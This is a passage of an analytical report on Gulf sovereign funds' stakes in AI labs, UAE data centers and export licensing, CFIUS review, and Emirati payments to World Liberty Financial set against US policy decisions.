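- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security

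A foreign investor has no vote on who serves as a trustee. The trustees know Washington far better than Abu Dhabi, and two of them have worked for years on American security policy. If the trust gives any government an informal advantage, it is probably the American government, though no trustee represents that government.

A nonprofit foundation has appointed OpenAI's board since the company restructured in October 2025, so SoftBank cannot elect a majority of directors despite its large stake.

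### Information and the promise of more money

A passive investor may still learn a lot about a lab. Anything a lab tells MGX's board reaches the fund's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, a senior security official who can compare it with what other labs in the fund's portfolio have reported. A lab's private accounts could show how much it plans to spend on chips, where it wants to build and which customers it depends on. That information would help a government negotiate with the lab, but it wouldn't be enough to copy the lab's models.

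The prospect of future funding gave Gulf governments more leverage over Anthropic in 2025 than at the end of 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Gulf sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had ignored until its $13 billion round, when it named the Qatar Investment Authority a "significant" investor. A year later, Anthropic had raised far more from others and could sell shares to the public, which weakened the "soft power" that Amodei had feared.

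That power could return if Anthropic's revenue stopped growing or the stock market fell. The cash Anthropic held before its listing, plus everything it and its shareholders raised in November, comes to less than a third of its computing commitments, so in either case it would again be reluctant to offend a fund that could invest $10 billion.

A threat to sell is much weaker. When MGX sells shares, another investor buys them, and no money leaves the lab. A sudden sale of $20 billion could lower the share price for a while, which would make it more expensive for the lab to raise money or pay employees in stock. But MGX would get a worse price for its shares, and it could carry out the threat only once.

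American investors can also influence a lab, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, may have done so more than any Gulf fund. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon triggered the June conflict over Anthropic's models. Amazon's Class N shares have almost no votes, so if Fortune is right, its relationship with Washington mattered more than its rights as a shareholder.

### Data centers and energy

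A host government gains more power from a data center than from a small shareholding in a lab. It controls the electricity supply, the permits and the police, and can use them without a seat on the lab's board. The lab cannot move the building or the power plant, though it can send its customers' requests to computers elsewhere.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers within a planned five-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. A preliminary agreement between the US and the UAE that month would have allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Amodei opposed large data centers in the Gulf for this reason, even while seeking Gulf money.

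The UAE has only partial control over such a site, because the chips come from American companies and need US export licenses. Washington could stop an expansion by refusing to license more chips, and Abu Dhabi could shut down the chips already installed. A lab with a large share of its computing in the Gulf would have to stay on good terms with both governments, and its potential losses from a dispute between them would grow as it built more there.

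### The criticism of authoritarian investors

In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI, above all China's. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article in The Intercept, Biddle (2026) objects that the paper never mentions that Abu Dhabi, a repressive monarchy, owns part of the company. He calls this a double standard and considers Anthropic as "ethically flexible" as its competitors.

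Anthropic's fullest answer is still Amodei's 2025 message to staff, in which he argues that the company would only hurt itself if it alone refused Gulf money. OpenAI makes a more positive case for its Gulf projects, presenting them as a way to spread American AI before countries turn to China.

Amodei's answer only partly addresses the charge of hypocrisy. He was candid with employees in a message that later leaked, but the public paper didn't mention the investor. The paper was about competition with China, and a company may avoid insulting a shareholder without being asked, so the omission doesn't show that Abu Dhabi influenced the paper. But soft power would produce the same kind of omission, and nobody could prove it from the text.

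Biddle's criticism also concerns a harm that CFIUS does not examine and US investment law does not address. A fund with no access to technology may pose no risk to American security and still earn $20 billion for a government that jails its critics.

### Emirati money in World Liberty Financial

A foreign government can also seek influence over the officials who review its investments. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. *American National Security for Sale*, by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee, lists press reports about Emirati money in the company alongside ten US decisions that helped the UAE.

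The staff take their account of the main payment from The Wall Street Journal. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon secretly agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for about $500 million. Entities belonging to the Trump family reportedly received at least $187 million at the start, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. Peng Xiao, the head of G42, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, joined World Liberty's board.

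The table gives the dates that matter most for AI and investment review.

| Date | Emirati business with World Liberty | US decision |
|---|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | Tahnoon-linked company agrees to buy 49 percent | |
| March 31, 2025 | | Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance for G42's investment |
| Early May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use its digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance | |
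| May 8, 2025 | | Treasury announces the fast track for known investors |
| May 13, 2025 | | Commerce says it will drop the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports to the UAE |
| May 14, 2025 | | Preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year |
| November 19, 2025 | | Commerce authorizes 35,000 advanced chips for G42 |

World Liberty could earn money from the Binance deal for as long as Binance held the currency, because companies that issue such digital dollars invest the real dollars behind them and keep the interest. At a yield of 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the staff cite.

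#### What the dates can prove

The sequence of payments and decisions is well documented, but the motive is not. The Senate staff refer to "Trump family corruption" on the cover of their publication, but in the text they say only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a scheme in which the UAE paid for favors. They cite no message or witness connecting a payment to a decision.

Some of the decisions have other plausible explanations. Unnamed sources told Reuters that CFIUS had seemed close to approving the Cerebras deal in late 2024, before the World Liberty purchase. The fast track is open to investors from many countries, and American chip companies had campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule. In November 2025 Commerce authorized the same number of chips for Saudi Arabia's Humain as for G42.

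Other facts support the staff's suspicion. The UAE had lobbied for years for a faster CFIUS process, and the announcement of one came about a week after the Binance deal. The staff also cite a Financial Times report that American intelligence had found that G42 supplied technology China used to improve its missiles. They add that G42 had moved its Chinese holdings to another Abu Dhabi firm instead of truly giving them up. The intelligence is not public, but if it is accurate, the government had a serious reason to refuse G42 the chips it later licensed.

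The White House denies any conflict of interest and says that Trump's assets are in a trust that his children manage. In February 2026 Trump told reporters that he did not know about the Emirati investment and that his sons were handling the business. His statement answers the charge that he negotiated the deal, but the trust does not stop him from benefiting or from learning who paid.

The purchase also exposes a weakness in CFIUS's design. A foreign stake of 49 percent with two board seats would ordinarily be more than enough to give the committee authority over an American company. But the committee's members serve a president whose family was selling the stake, and only he could have prohibited the sale. No public record of a review exists, though any filing would be confidential.

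For a Gulf government, a business tie of this kind could be worth more than shares in a lab. MGX's votes cannot change Anthropic's policy, but a president decides whether MGX may buy a larger stake, how many chips reach Abu Dhabi and whether a lab may build there. The Senate staff have not shown that the UAE bought such decisions, but investment law offers little protection against a government that tries to buy them.

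### Three views of the effect on Washington's control

Foreign capital makes a lab easier for Washington to control when the stake is large and comes with board seats. CFIUS has authority over a lab only if there is a foreign buyer, and it can then demand audits, security officers and limits on data. Among the leading labs, SoftBank's position in OpenAI is the closest example. This is much less true of the Gulf funds, whose stakes appear to carry none of the rights that CFIUS needs to claim authority.

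Foreign money could make labs harder to control, though Anthropic's case offers only weak support for this. A company that can raise billions in Abu Dhabi and Doha can better afford to lose a federal contract, and a friendly foreign ruler may speak up for it in Washington. Anthropic defied the Pentagon in the same month that four state-linked funds invested in it, but many American investors joined that round too, and the company would probably have had enough money without Gulf money. Its foreign shareholders did not help it in June, when it obeyed the export order at once.

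The third view, that small foreign stakes change little, fits the public record best so far. In both of the year's confrontations with Anthropic, the government used powers that did not depend on foreign ownership, and no foreign fund is known to have changed a lab's policy. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because CFIUS works in secret and an investor's influence may consist of things a lab decides not to say. The evidence also comes from a period when capital was plentiful. A lab that was short of money and had half its computers in the Gulf would be much more vulnerable to foreign pressure, even if the fund's stake was still only 1 percent.
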